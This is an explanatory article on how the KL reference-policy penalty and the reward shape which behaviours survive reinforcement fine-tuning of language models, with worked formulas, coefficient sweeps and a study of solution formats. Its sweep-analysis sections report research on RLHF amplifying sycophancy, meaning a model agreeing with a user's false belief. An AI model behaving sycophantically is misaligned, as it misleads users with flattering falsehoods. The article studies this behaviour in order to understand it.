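# KL-coefficient sweeps: does a behaviour survive reinforcement fine-tuning because of the reference-policy penalty or the reward?

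## Background: the reference-policy penalty and three reasons a behaviour survives

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training in which the model learns from scores on its own responses. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and a scoring procedure gives each one a number, called the reward. A parameter update makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, then the process repeats with new responses. The *policy* is the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and the *initial policy* is the model at the start of a run.

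Many runs also penalise the policy for moving away from a fixed earlier model, called the reference policy. If a behaviour of the reference policy survives training, the penalty or the reward may have preserved it, or nothing in the run may have acted on it. Researchers usually try to separate these three possibilities by repeating the run with a larger penalty, a smaller one and none.

### Rewards and algorithms

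In most current work, the reward comes from one of two sources. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, is trained to predict which response they prefer. The reward model then scores the policy's output. In *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program scores the output, for example by checking a mathematical answer against the known one or running unit tests on code. RLVR spread quickly after the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025.

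Most reinforcement fine-tuning uses one of two algorithms or a variant of one. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO, 2017) trains an extra network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward. It then raises or lowers the probability of a response's tokens according to the *advantage*, which is the actual reward minus that estimate. PPO also clips its updates, so that once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction since the response was sampled, moving it further in the same direction does not improve the training objective. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO, 2024) keeps the clipping but drops the critic. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and uses their mean reward as the estimate, so a response's advantage is its reward minus the mean (divided, in the original version, by the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

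Clipping is easy to confuse with the reference-policy penalty because both limit how far the policy moves. But clipping limits movement from a recent snapshot of the policy, and that snapshot is updated during training, so the policy can still move any distance over a long run through small steps. Runs without the penalty usually still use clipping.

### The penalty

The *reference policy* is the fixed model from which the penalty measures distance. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the usual choice for RLHF is the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning as another option. The reference policy is therefore often, but not always, the same model as the initial policy.

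The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over responses y,

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ).

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If a reference policy opens 90% of its answers with "Great question!" and a trained policy opens 50% of them that way, with nothing else changed, KL(policy || reference) is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1), or −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Swapping the two distributions gives 0.37, so the order matters. In the order that reinforcement fine-tuning normally uses, the divergence is large when the trained policy often does what the reference policy rarely did. It would be 2.30 nats for a policy that never used the phrase, but only 0.11 for one that always used it.

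Training with the penalty then looks for the policy that maximises

E[r] − β · KL(policy || reference),

where E[r] is the average reward and β, the *KL coefficient*, sets the price of divergence in units of reward. Suppose answers without "Great question!" earn 0.1 more than answers with it. Going from 90% to 50% raises the average reward by 0.04. With β at 0.1 that move costs 0.051 and does not pay, although a smaller cut would. With β at 0.01 it costs 0.005 and pays easily. (The best trade-off has a closed formula, which multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by an exponential of the reward.)

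Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so implementations estimate the divergence from sampled responses by comparing the log-probabilities that the two models give to each token. Some recipes subtract the estimate from the reward, and others put it in the training loss. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, subtracts it from the reward with PPO and puts it in the loss with GRPO. Such details can change the strength of the penalty. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a later DeepSeek model, the estimator in the original GRPO recipe gives disproportionately large weight to tokens that the policy has made much rarer than they are under the reference policy. The resulting updates were noisy enough to destabilise training, and DeepSeek corrected the estimator. The tokens that make up a fading behaviour become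 rarer in this way, so the same β can preserve the behaviour more strongly in one codebase than in another.

### Where the penalty came from

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the objective to work on optimal control by Kappen and Todorov in the 2000s. Jaques, Gu and colleagues applied it to networks that generate sequences in *Sequence Tutor* (2016, published at a conference in 2017). They trained a recurrent network on melodies, kept a fixed copy, and rewarded a second copy for obeying rules of music theory while penalising its divergence from the fixed one. They did the same with strings that describe drug-like molecules. They objected that earlier work used pretraining only to get reinforcement learning started, and that the reward then overwrote what the network had learned from data. This is a problem when the reward is a handful of hand-written rules that nobody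 fully trusts. They also wanted varied output, which the KL term encourages because it contains an entropy bonus.

RLHF inherited its version of the penalty from OpenAI. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles, using a reward model trained on human choices among four candidate texts. They subtracted β times the log-ratio of policy to pretrained model from every reward. One reason was that a reward model is only reliable on text like its training data, so a policy that moves far from that text can score highly for bad writing. Another reason was to preserve fluency. Raters in the style tasks judged only style, and the researchers relied on the KL term to keep the continuations coherent and on topic. When they used a sentiment classifier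 as the reward, allowing more divergence led to higher reward but less natural text.

In the style tasks, the penalty was meant to preserve what the reward did not measure, so a behaviour that survives there because of the penalty is an intended result.

Ziegler and colleagues also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For some experiments, they therefore adjusted β during training to reach a target divergence. The divergence a run actually reaches, its *realised KL*, is a separate quantity from the coefficient.

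Lambert writes that when over-optimisation isn't restrained well enough, models repeat text, suddenly change language, produce floods of special characters, or write mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in a wildly wrong answer. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a thesis, gives a more abstract justification for the penalty. It treats the reference policy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence, so that training with the penalty approximates a Bayesian update. The thesis also remarks that the motivation for the penalty "is not widely understood", five years after its adoption for language models.

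### Three explanations for one stock phrase

The model in the earlier example opens its answers with "Great question!". After a team fine-tunes it on mathematics problems or human preferences, it still does this about as often as before. Why does the behaviour survive?

The phrase may be *anchored by the penalty*. In this case the phrase lowers the reward, perhaps because raters find it grating, but dropping it would raise the reward by less than it would raise the divergence penalty. The arithmetic above with β at 0.1 is at least partly a case of this, since the phrase would become somewhat less frequent and then level off.

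The behaviour may also be *favoured by the reward*, meaning that responses with the complimentary phrase receive higher rewards than responses without it. Raters may simply like the compliment. The link can also be indirect, if the phrase tends to precede a step-by-step answer that is more often correct.

The remaining possibility is that neither the reward nor the penalty acted on the phrase during training. The penalty acts only on differences from the reference policy, so it has no effect on a habit that has not changed. The reward can also have no effect. In GRPO, advantages within a group sum to zero, so if every response in the group begins with "Great question!", the upward push on those words from the good responses cancels the downward push from the bad ones. The cancellation is exact if no token hits the clip and the recipe does not weight responses by length. If the phrase appears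 in 99% of answers and each group has eight, every answer contains the phrase in about 92% of groups. The other 8% include at least one answer without it, but a checker that compares only the final number with the known result gives no credit for either kind of opening.

Lambert collects evidence that this sort of inertia is common. In several experiments, reinforcement learning disturbed a model's earlier abilities less than supervised training did. He attributes this to the model learning from its own samples, with or without an explicit penalty.

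A run at β = 0 still depends on the model it starts from. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out that the objective then no longer includes the base model, which makes forgetting possible. But the starting probabilities still affect the result. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds that without the penalty a policy collapses onto whichever valid strategies had the largest initial probability. If two ways of solving a problem are equally correct, the policy settles on the one that was more common at the start. A behaviour can therefore persist at β = 0, and even spread, when the reward neither favours nor penalises it. Its survival rules out anchoring by the penalty in that run, but does not by itself show that the reward favours it.

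The three labels also apply to a behaviour only within a particular run. Under the same reward, the same phrase can be anchored at β = 0.1 and disappear at β = 0.01.

How to remove the phrase depends on why it survived. If the penalty preserves it, the team can lower β or use a reference policy that lacks the habit. If the reward favours it, lowering β won't help and may make things worse, so the team has to fix the raters' instructions, the reward model or the checker. If training put no pressure on it, β is irrelevant. The team then has to create the missing contrast, for instance by getting some samples without the phrase and giving the rest slightly less reward, or remove the habit with supervised training before the run begins.

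Predicting whether a behaviour will last also depends on knowing why it has survived. A laboratory may rely on a habit more important than a greeting, such as reasoning that a human reader can follow. If only the penalty preserves that habit, it is at risk when an engineer sets β to zero to save memory. If training has put no pressure on the habit, it is safe until a new reward affects it.

### Who still uses it

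Engineers do sometimes set β to zero, which removes the penalty. Most RLHF implementations still include it as of 2026, according to Lambert. In RLVR, practice split during 2025. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the open attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results. DAPO (from ByteDance), Open-Reasoner-Zero (StepFun), Dr. GRPO, SRPO, MiMo (Xiaomi) and Skywork-OR1 left the penalty out, while Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it. Skywork-OR1's developers dropped it after running their own comparison. Both groups reported strong results.

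Open-Reasoner-Zero reports that the penalty significantly restricted the growth of response length. The starting model gave short answers, and this behaviour persisted more with the penalty on. That looks like anchoring, though the project was not set up to study it.

By the end of 2025, *Olmo 3*, the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, described removing the penalty as "common practice". The report says Olmo 3 omits it because this allows less restricted updates and had not led to over-optimisation or instability. DeepSeek-V3.2 keeps the penalty but varies its strength by domain, and its developers found that a weak penalty or none at all can work better for mathematics. A reference-policy penalty therefore cannot explain why a behaviour survives Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage, while for DeepSeek-V3.2 the answer could differ between mathematics and other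 domains.

Recipes from 2026 are just as mixed, sometimes for practical reasons. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a project on science and mathematics problems, dropped the penalty because the policy and the reference model would not both fit in the memory of two GPUs. *DeepTool* (2026), on models that call external tools, includes a KL term in its loss but lists the coefficient as 0.0. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) still includes the term in its statement of a generic RLVR objective. A formula in a methods section is therefore weak evidence that a penalty was active, and the hyperparameter table is a more reliable source.

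Some penalties measure distance from the policy's own previous snapshot instead of a fixed reference. The Kimi team at Moonshot AI used one in the 2025 method that Zhang and colleagues describe. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same kind of penalty, with β = 0.04, in its GRPO baseline for models trained from scratch, and reports that training collapsed without it when rewards were sparse. Such a penalty stabilises each update, but varying its coefficient would not test whether a fixed reference policy keeps a behaviour in place.

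OpenAI's 2019 paper gave its formula, learning rates and the controller for β, but the companies behind today's leading closed models mostly do not disclose whether they use a reference-policy penalty, in which stages, or at what strength.

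## What theory predicts when the coefficient changes

A *sweep* is a set of training runs that differ only in β, usually including one with β at zero. For any β above zero, a formula gives the policy that perfect training would reach. As β decreases, the share of that policy's responses that show a given behaviour rises or falls depending on whether the reward favours the behaviour.

### The optimal policy

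For a given prompt, let π_ref(y) be the reference policy's probability of response y, π(y) the trained policy's probability and r(y) the reward. The quantity to maximise is

J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β Σ π(y)·log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

Since r(y) equals β·log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y)·log( π(y) / [π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)] ).

The terms in square brackets do not add up to 1 over all responses, so they aren't yet a probability distribution. Dividing them by their total, Z, makes them one:

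π_β(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

In terms of this distribution, the objective is

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π || π_β).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, so π_β is the unique optimal policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses the derivation above and notes that any other policy falls short of the optimum by exactly β·KL(π || π_β).

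The optimal policy multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward divided by β, then rescales. In the running example, the reference odds of opening with "Great question!" are 9 to 1, and omitting the phrase earns 0.1 more reward. At β = 0.1, the odds are multiplied by exp(−1) and fall to 3.3 to 1, so 77% of answers open with the phrase. At β = 0.01, the factor is exp(−10), and fewer than one answer in 2,000 does.

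*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) uses this formula to make the Bayesian view of the penalty exact. The evidence about response y is exp(r(y)/β) and the posterior is π_β, so β sets how much the evidence counts. When β is very large, the evidence counts for almost nothing and the posterior stays close to the reference policy. In this view, training is variational inference, a way of approximating the posterior.

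Korbak and colleagues point out that, on this reading, fine-tuning can go wrong either because the posterior is a bad target or because training fails to reach a good one. The formula describes only the target. Either problem could cause a surprising result in a sweep.

### Only the ratio of reward to β matters

The reward and β enter the formula only as r/β. Multiplying every reward by ten therefore changes the optimum exactly as dividing β by ten does, so a team that rescales its rewards between runs has in effect changed β. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimum, because the constant cancels against Z. The same β can therefore act differently in two projects if their reward scales differ, even if they use the same estimator.

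Some recipes rescale the reward automatically. The original GRPO, for example, divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group but leaves the penalty, a separate term in the loss, unchanged. With pass/fail rewards and large groups, that standard deviation averages about 0.5 on a prompt the policy solves half the time and about 0.1 on a prompt it solves 1% of the time. The reward on the harder prompt therefore counts about five times as much relative to the same penalty.

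GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, deliberately rescale rewards so that the optimal policy gives substantial probability to all high-reward regions.

### How the share of a behaviour changes

Let B be a behaviour that each response either shows or does not, and P(B) the share of the optimal policy's responses that show it. It is easier to work with 1/β, which grows as the penalty weakens. The logarithm of the formula is

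log π_β(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z.

When 1/β rises by a small amount, the middle term rises at rate r(y), and log Z rises at rate E[r], the optimal policy's average reward. A response therefore gains probability if its reward is above the current average and loses it otherwise. Adding up the changes over all responses that show B gives P(B)·(E[r | B] − E[r]). The overall average is itself a mixture of the average with B and the average without it, so this becomes

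dP(B)/d(1/β) = P(B)·(1 − P(B))·(E[r | B] − E[r | not B]).

The last bracket is the *reward gap*, the average reward of responses with the behaviour minus the average reward of responses without it. All the averages are over responses from π_β, not from the reference policy.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general version that covers any numerical feature of a response. The feature's average changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward. If the feature is the reward itself, the rate is the reward's variance, which is never negative. So the average reward at the optimum cannot fall as β falls. If the average reward does fall in a real sweep, at least one run is not at its optimum.

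The usual test relies on the sign of the reward gap. As β falls, a behaviour maintained by the penalty becomes less common, because its reward gap is negative and the weaker penalty offsets less of it. A behaviour with a positive gap becomes more common, and one with a zero gap keeps the share it had in the reference policy.

Very common and very rare behaviours change slowly because of the factor P(B)·(1 − P(B)). With the same reward gap of −0.1 and β = 0.1, a behaviour at 50% in the reference policy drops to 27%, while one at 99% drops only to 97.3%. Plotting the log-odds, log(P(B)/(1 − P(B))), is therefore better, because they change at a rate equal to the reward gap alone. Shapira and colleagues draw a related conclusion about sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief. If a model is so confident in the facts that it almost never agrees, there is almost no sycophancy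 for optimisation to amplify.

The gap is between all responses with B and all responses without it, whatever else differs, so it also reflects indirect links, such as a phrase that tends to precede correct answers.

One can also estimate the gap without training, by scoring samples of both kinds. Shapira and colleagues did this with prompts that contain a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt they sampled 128 responses, half under an instruction to agree with the user and half under an instruction to correct the error, and scored them with three open reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The sign of the gap predicted whether sycophancy rose or fell under optimisation. They warn that the two instructions may also have produced different styles, such as more encouraging language in the agreeing answers, which could account for part of the gap. An estimate from the reference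 policy's samples also gives only the starting slope of the curve.

### A worked example

Suppose 20% of the reference policy's responses show B, all of these earn the same reward, and all other responses earn a different one. The gap then stays constant as β changes. The odds of B are 0.25 under the reference policy and 0.25·exp(gap/β) under the optimal policy.

| β | Gap of −0.1 | Gap of 0 | Gap of +0.1 |
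|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 18.4% | 20% | 21.6% |
| 0.1 | 8.4% | 20% | 40.5% |
| 0.05 | 3.3% | 20% | 64.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.001% | 20% | 99.98% |

At β = 1 the three cases are hard to tell apart because the expected change is only 1.6 percentage points, and a measurement from 1,000 responses has a standard error of about 1.3. The curves separate once β falls to about the size of the gap, where the odds have changed by a factor of e, or about 2.7. So a sweep over large coefficients can look flat even when the behaviour clearly raises or lowers the reward.

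These numbers assume the usual penalty, KL(policy || reference). *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses the reverse, KL(reference || policy), for a policy that chooses among strategies with different rewards. Under that penalty, the optimal share of the inferior strategies is at most β times their share in the reference policy, divided by the reward gap. As β falls, their share therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to β, much more slowly than the exponential decline under the usual penalty. In the example with a gap of −0.1, the optimal share is 7.0% at β = 0.05 and 1.8% at β = 0.01.

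### Why two values of β can mislead

In most real cases the reward varies within each group of responses, and the gap changes with β. It can even change sign. Take a prompt with three possible outputs:

| Output | Shows B? | Reference probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| b | no | 0.49 | 0 |
| c | no | 0.01 | 1 |

Output a might be a common method that earns partial credit, b a common failure and c a rare excellent solution. Under the reference policy, responses without B earn only 0.02 on average, so B looks better. When β starts to fall, probability moves from b to a. But c, which starts with very low probability, gains faster than a and eventually makes up most of the responses without B.

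P(B) is 50% in the reference policy and rises to 71% at β = 0.5. It peaks at 78% near β = 0.26, where b and c are equally probable and the gap is zero. As β decreases further, P(B) falls to 25% at β = 0.1 and then approaches zero.

A researcher who compares the reference policy with a run at β = 0.5 concludes that the reward favours B. Comparing β = 0.5 with β = 0.1 suggests that the penalty was preserving B. At β ≈ 0.128, B's share is back at exactly 50%, so someone who ran only that coefficient would conclude that the reward ignores B. Each of the first two conclusions holds for part of the curve, but the third is wrong almost everywhere on it.

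The change in log-odds between two coefficients equals the average gap over that interval times the change in 1/β, so two runs give only the average gap. Here, that average is about −0.25 between β = 0.5 and β = 0.1, although the gap is positive at β = 0.5.

Shapira and colleagues give the general form of this example in an appendix. Every response with the behaviour earns a reward of 1. Most responses without it earn 0, but a few earn a reward R greater than 1. If those few are rare enough that responses without the behaviour average less than 1, weak optimisation amplifies the behaviour and strong optimisation suppresses it. This is hard to rule out in advance because the responses that earn R may be too rare to appear in a sample from the reference policy.

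Averaging over prompts can also hide effects. If B starts at 50% on every prompt, and the gap is +0.1 on half of them and −0.1 on the other half, then at β = 0.1 B's share is 73% on the first half and 27% on the second, but the average is still 50%.

### Pass/fail rewards

In RLVR the reward is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The formula then multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so for every β above zero the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's proportions among correct answers. If the reference policy's correct solutions to a problem use algebra three times as often as geometry, the optimal policy's correct solutions do too.

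As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy with its incorrect answers filtered out. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) proves this limit and proposes the filtered distribution as an explicit training target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman) calls it the filtered model and shows that it is the closest to the reference policy of all distributions that contain only correct answers.

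This limits how far a behaviour's share can move. Suppose 20% of the reference policy's responses to a prompt show B, and 60% of those are correct, compared with 40% of the rest. The gap is +0.2, twice as large as in the earlier table, but B's share rises only to 27.3%, its share among the reference policy's correct answers, and reaches that level by about β = 0.1. As incorrect answers disappear, the gap closes and the reward stops changing B's share. With the two success rates swapped, B falls to 14.3% and stays there. A plateau at low β therefore does not show that the reward had no effect on the behaviour at higher β. On a single prompt, the curve cannot reverse, because a reversal requires at least three levels of reward. An average over easy and hard prompts can still reverse, because the prompts reach their plateaus at different values of β.

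How soon the plateau arrives depends on how often the reference policy is already correct. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* calculates the β at which the optimal policy is correct 90% of the time. This β is 0.23 if the reference policy is correct 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it is correct half the time. A reference policy already at 90% needs no training, so the corresponding β is infinite. Dymetman concludes that results at a fixed β are hard to compare across base models, and suggests fixing the target success rate and deriving β from it.

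Many sweeps use much smaller coefficients than these. At β = 0.05, the factor exp(1/β) is about 485 million. Even if the reference policy solved a problem only once in a thousand attempts, the optimal policy would fail only about twice in a million. Lowering β to 0.01 would barely change this optimum. If real runs at 0.05 and 0.01 behave differently, the cause is probably how training proceeds, or a penalty or reward that doesn't match the formula.

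*Rate or Fate?* (2026) splits the divergence for pass/fail rewards into one part that measures the change in the balance between correct and incorrect answers, and others that measure changes within each class. At the optimum, only the first part is above zero, and by Dymetman's formulas it can never exceed −log of the reference policy's success rate, which is 2.3 nats at a 10% success rate and 0.7 at 50%. If the realised KL on a prompt is higher than that, the policy has changed in ways that optimising the reward did not require.

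### Why β = 0 is not the end of the curve

Without the penalty (β = 0), training maximises only the average reward. Every policy that always answers correctly achieves the maximum, whether it gives all the correct answers in the reference policy's proportions or repeats a single memorised one. Infinitely many policies are therefore optimal, and the formula for the optimum no longer applies because it divides by β. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* calls this a degeneracy of pass/fail rewards.

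Any β above zero, however small, breaks the tie in favour of the filtered model, but at β = 0 the tie remains. The result of a run at β = 0 depends on where training started and the path it took, so it need not resemble the optimum for very small β.

A small calculation shows how much the update method matters. Suppose the policy is a table with one adjustable score (a logit) per answer, and it starts with two correct answers at 30% and 10% and a wrong one at 60%. One possible update multiplies each answer's probability by the exponential of a step size times its advantage, then rescales the probabilities. The two correct answers always have the same advantage, so their probabilities stay at a ratio of 3 to 1 and the policy ends at the filtered model.

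Ordinary gradient ascent on the scores behaves differently, even though it starts from the same policy and maximises the same objective with β at zero. It changes each score in proportion to the answer's current probability times its advantage, so the more common correct answer gains faster. That answer is about 8 times as likely as the rarer correct one by the time 90% of answers are correct, and 24 times as likely at 99%. The rarer answer disappears in the limit. This matches the collapse onto initially common strategies that *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* derives.

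A large network shares its parameters across all its answers and follows neither rule exactly, but a behaviour's growth at β = 0 clearly does not prove that the reward favours it.

Researchers disagree about how to describe the cause of the loss of diversity. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward and says that the KL penalty only opposes the resulting pressure. It proposes dividing the reward by the probability of the outcome to offset the advantage of common answers. GX-Chen et al. argue that the penalised objective itself leads to a loss of diversity, whatever algorithm optimises it. The two accounts can be reconciled. If 95% of the reference policy's correct answers use one method, the optimum at every β above zero preserves that imbalance, and training can make it worse. But when one method earns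 slightly more than another, a low β turns the small difference into a large one.

### Runs that do not reach the optimum

Real runs often end before they reach π_β. Under the multiplicative update from the previous example, with step size η and no penalty, the policy after t updates is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(η·t·r(y)). This is the optimal policy for β = 1/(ηt), so stopping an unpenalized run after t updates gives the same policy as training with that β to convergence.

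If the behaviour starts at 20% with a constant gap of −0.1 and training stops when ηt reaches 10, its share falls to 8.4% without a penalty. With small steps, the same calculation gives 8.5% at β = 0.001 and 8.8% at β = 0.01. A run at β = 0.01 would almost eliminate the behaviour if it reached its optimum. A researcher who compared only these three runs would see nearly equal shares and might conclude that the reward has no effect on the behaviour. The drop from the reference policy's 20% shows that the reward works against it. The behaviour survives at β = 0 because training was too short, a possibility that removing the penalty does not rule out.

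Longer training doesn't always solve the problem, because a real network may be unable to represent π_β. Training then leads to the best policy the network can represent. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with three-token sequences from a three-token vocabulary. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27 sequences. The trained model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first token when it chooses the last.

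Because the example is so small, Dymetman could compute everything exactly. The filtered model gives about half its probability to the three sequences that repeat one token, such as 0-0-0. The trained model gives them 97% at β = 0.2, and at β = 0.1 it gives 97% to 0-0-0 alone. All nine correct sequences earn the same reward, so the formula predicts no change in their relative proportions. Repetition increased because it is an easy way for a model with so little memory to be correct. In a sweep, the reward would appear to favour repetition over the other correct sequences.

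Dymetman then gave the model enough memory to represent the filtered model. It still collapsed at small β when training started from the reference policy, but collapsed much less when training started from a solution found at a larger β. So the result depends on where training starts as well as on the coefficient. The experiment uses a toy model with 27 possible outputs, and Dymetman presents the extension to language models as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

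Sampling also causes drift. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) simulated GRPO on a table of 300 responses that included two sets of correct answers with identical rewards. When the two sets started equally probable, they stayed equal in the limit of infinitely many samples per update. With groups of 8, 16 or 32 samples, one set gained a lead by chance and later updates enlarged it. This effect was stronger with smaller groups.

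They then ran 900 trials at β = 0.01 and β = 0.05 with two sets of correct answers, one the same size as the other or smaller. In 92.4% of the trials, one set became so rare within 1,000 steps that a group contained fewer than one example of it on average. It rose back above that level within the next 200 updates in only 2.6% of those trials. The penalty was on throughout, and the optimum under it would have kept both sets at their original proportions. But training can do almost nothing to restore an answer that no longer appears in the samples. A behaviour that doesn't affect the reward can therefore vanish in such a run despite the penalty, depending partly on the random seed.

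## Solution formats inherited from pretraining

A language model pretrained on worked mathematics problems in several formats will write solutions in all of them, and reinforcement learning then tends to leave only one. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) tracked this narrowing at three values of the KL coefficient β. Developers rarely disclose their pretraining data, which makes it hard to trace a behaviour to its origin, so Zhao and colleagues pretrained small models from scratch on public data.

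### The design

The models have 150 million or 1 billion parameters. Nearly all of them learned from two collections of mathematical documents plus varying amounts of three sets of worked problems:

- TinyGSM has 12.3 million grade-school problems with Python solutions by GPT-3.5. Each solution is a function called simple_math_problem().
- OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million problems with code solutions by the open model Mixtral-8x7B. Special tags surround the code.
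- OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million problems with prose solutions by Llama 3.1 405B.

Zhao and colleagues identify the two code formats by searching for the function name or the tags. They count everything else as prose, so this category may include some malformed code.

They then trained the models for ten epochs (passes through the data) on questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A program ran the code or read the final answer from the prose, and the reward was 1 if the answer matched the known one and 0 otherwise. The format could therefore change the reward only by affecting whether the answer was correct. Most runs used PPO with β at 0.001, and some used 0 or 0.01. All comparisons between coefficients come from the 150M models.

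### Results at three coefficients

The main example is a 150M model with all three problem sets in its pretraining data. At β = 0.001, it switched almost completely to TinyGSM's format within the first epoch, and its accuracy rose fastest during the switch. Majority@64, the share of problems for which the most frequent of 64 sampled answers is correct, rose by about 5%. But pass@64, the share for which at least one of the 64 is correct, fell slightly towards the end.

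At β = 0.01, the model still shifted to answering mostly in TinyGSM's format, but some prose answers remained. Its pass@1 (accuracy with a single answer per problem) ended at about the same level, and pass@64 stayed steady.

Zhao and colleagues also tested all three coefficients on two mixtures, each pairing TinyGSM with just one of the other sets. TinyGSM's format became dominant in both. Results at β = 0 were similar to those at 0.001, and only β = 0.01 kept TinyGSM's format from completely replacing the other.

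The KL penalty appears to preserve the minority format. The format disappears when the penalty is weak or absent, so the reward was not maintaining it. Something in the low-β training runs also suppressed it.

### What was the penalty working against?

Anchoring in the strict sense is unlikely here. The KL coefficients are too small to outweigh a reward that is lower for prose, unless the difference in reward was very slight.

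With pass/fail rewards, the optimal policies at β = 0.01 and β = 0.001 are both almost identical to the filtered model, so runs that reached them would have kept the same amount of prose. The difference between the two runs must come from how training proceeded.

The size of the penalty supports the same conclusion. Suppose prose makes up 30% of the reference policy's correct answers to some problem. A policy that gives only the other correct answers has a divergence higher by −ln 0.7, or 0.36 nats. At β = 0.01 this adds a penalty of 0.0036 in reward, so an accuracy gain of about 0.4 percentage points would offset the penalty for dropping prose entirely. The equal pass@1 scores also suggest that the surviving prose lowered accuracy very little. If prose had been much less accurate than code, the run at 0.001 should have scored higher.

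The KL penalty more plausibly counteracts sampling drift, at least on problems that a model can solve in either format. It pushes the mix of formats back towards the original proportions, ten times as strongly at a coefficient of 0.01 as at 0.001.

Zhao and colleagues saw one case that looks like drift. They pretrained a 150M model on TinyGSM alone, whose solutions include a comment that repeats the question. Before PPO, the model used both single and double quotation marks around this comment, but after PPO it had settled on one style. Python treats the two styles alike, so the reward could favour one only if that style happened to occur with better solutions.

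The run at 0.01 may also just have been slower, in which case prose would have disappeared with more training. A longer run at the same coefficient could test this.

### The winning format need not be the best rewarded

In several of Zhao and colleagues' runs, the format that became dominant was not the better-rewarded one, so a researcher cannot reliably infer from the dominant format which one earned more reward.

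One 150M model had TinyGSM and four passes of OpenMathInstruct1 in its pretraining data. Before reinforcement learning it wrote 62% of its solutions in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's. Within an epoch it had converged on TinyGSM's format. The more common format therefore doesn't always win either. (The theory in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* predicts that it will, but only among strategies that are equally valid.)

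Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1. The new model started with similar proportions of each format, and its TinyGSM solutions were again more accurate at the start of training. But this time OpenMathInstruct1's format became dominant, and overall accuracy dropped, then dropped further near the end. They call this a failure mode of reinforcement learning and do not identify its cause.

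The way accuracy was measured may be part of the explanation. Each format's score covers only the problems on which the model chose that format. If the model writes TinyGSM code mostly for easy problems, TinyGSM will look more accurate even if both formats would do equally well on any given problem. Training is driven by the reward gap between answers to the same problem, which these scores don't measure.

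Larger models converged on different formats. A 1B model with all three sets in its pretraining data moved to prose, although at the start prose was its rarest format and TinyGSM's code was its most accurate. Another 1B model, pretrained on TinyGSM and four passes of OpenMathInstruct1, converged on OpenMathInstruct1's format, while the 150M model with the same data had converged on TinyGSM's. Both 1B models ended with higher accuracy than their 150M counterparts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better able to solve problems in prose, whereas small ones depend on simple, predictable code. If so, prose may have overtaken code in accuracy during fine-tuning, which an accuracy comparison made beforehand would miss.

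*Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites the study as evidence that the same post-training objective can lead to different outcomes depending on the pretraining data. The two OpenMathInstruct1 mixtures support that reading, but they also mean the loss of prose at β = 0 doesn't prove that the reward disfavoured it.

### GRPO did not preserve the minority format

When Zhao and colleagues repeated the main comparison with GRPO, the higher KL coefficient no longer preserved prose solutions. The model converged on TinyGSM's format at both 0.001 and 0.01.

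Training was also less stable. At a KL coefficient of 0.001, the GRPO run first moved towards prose, then abruptly switched to TinyGSM. Accuracy fell during the switch and recovered once the model settled on the new format. Stopping the run before the switch would have made prose look like the format that GRPO favoured.

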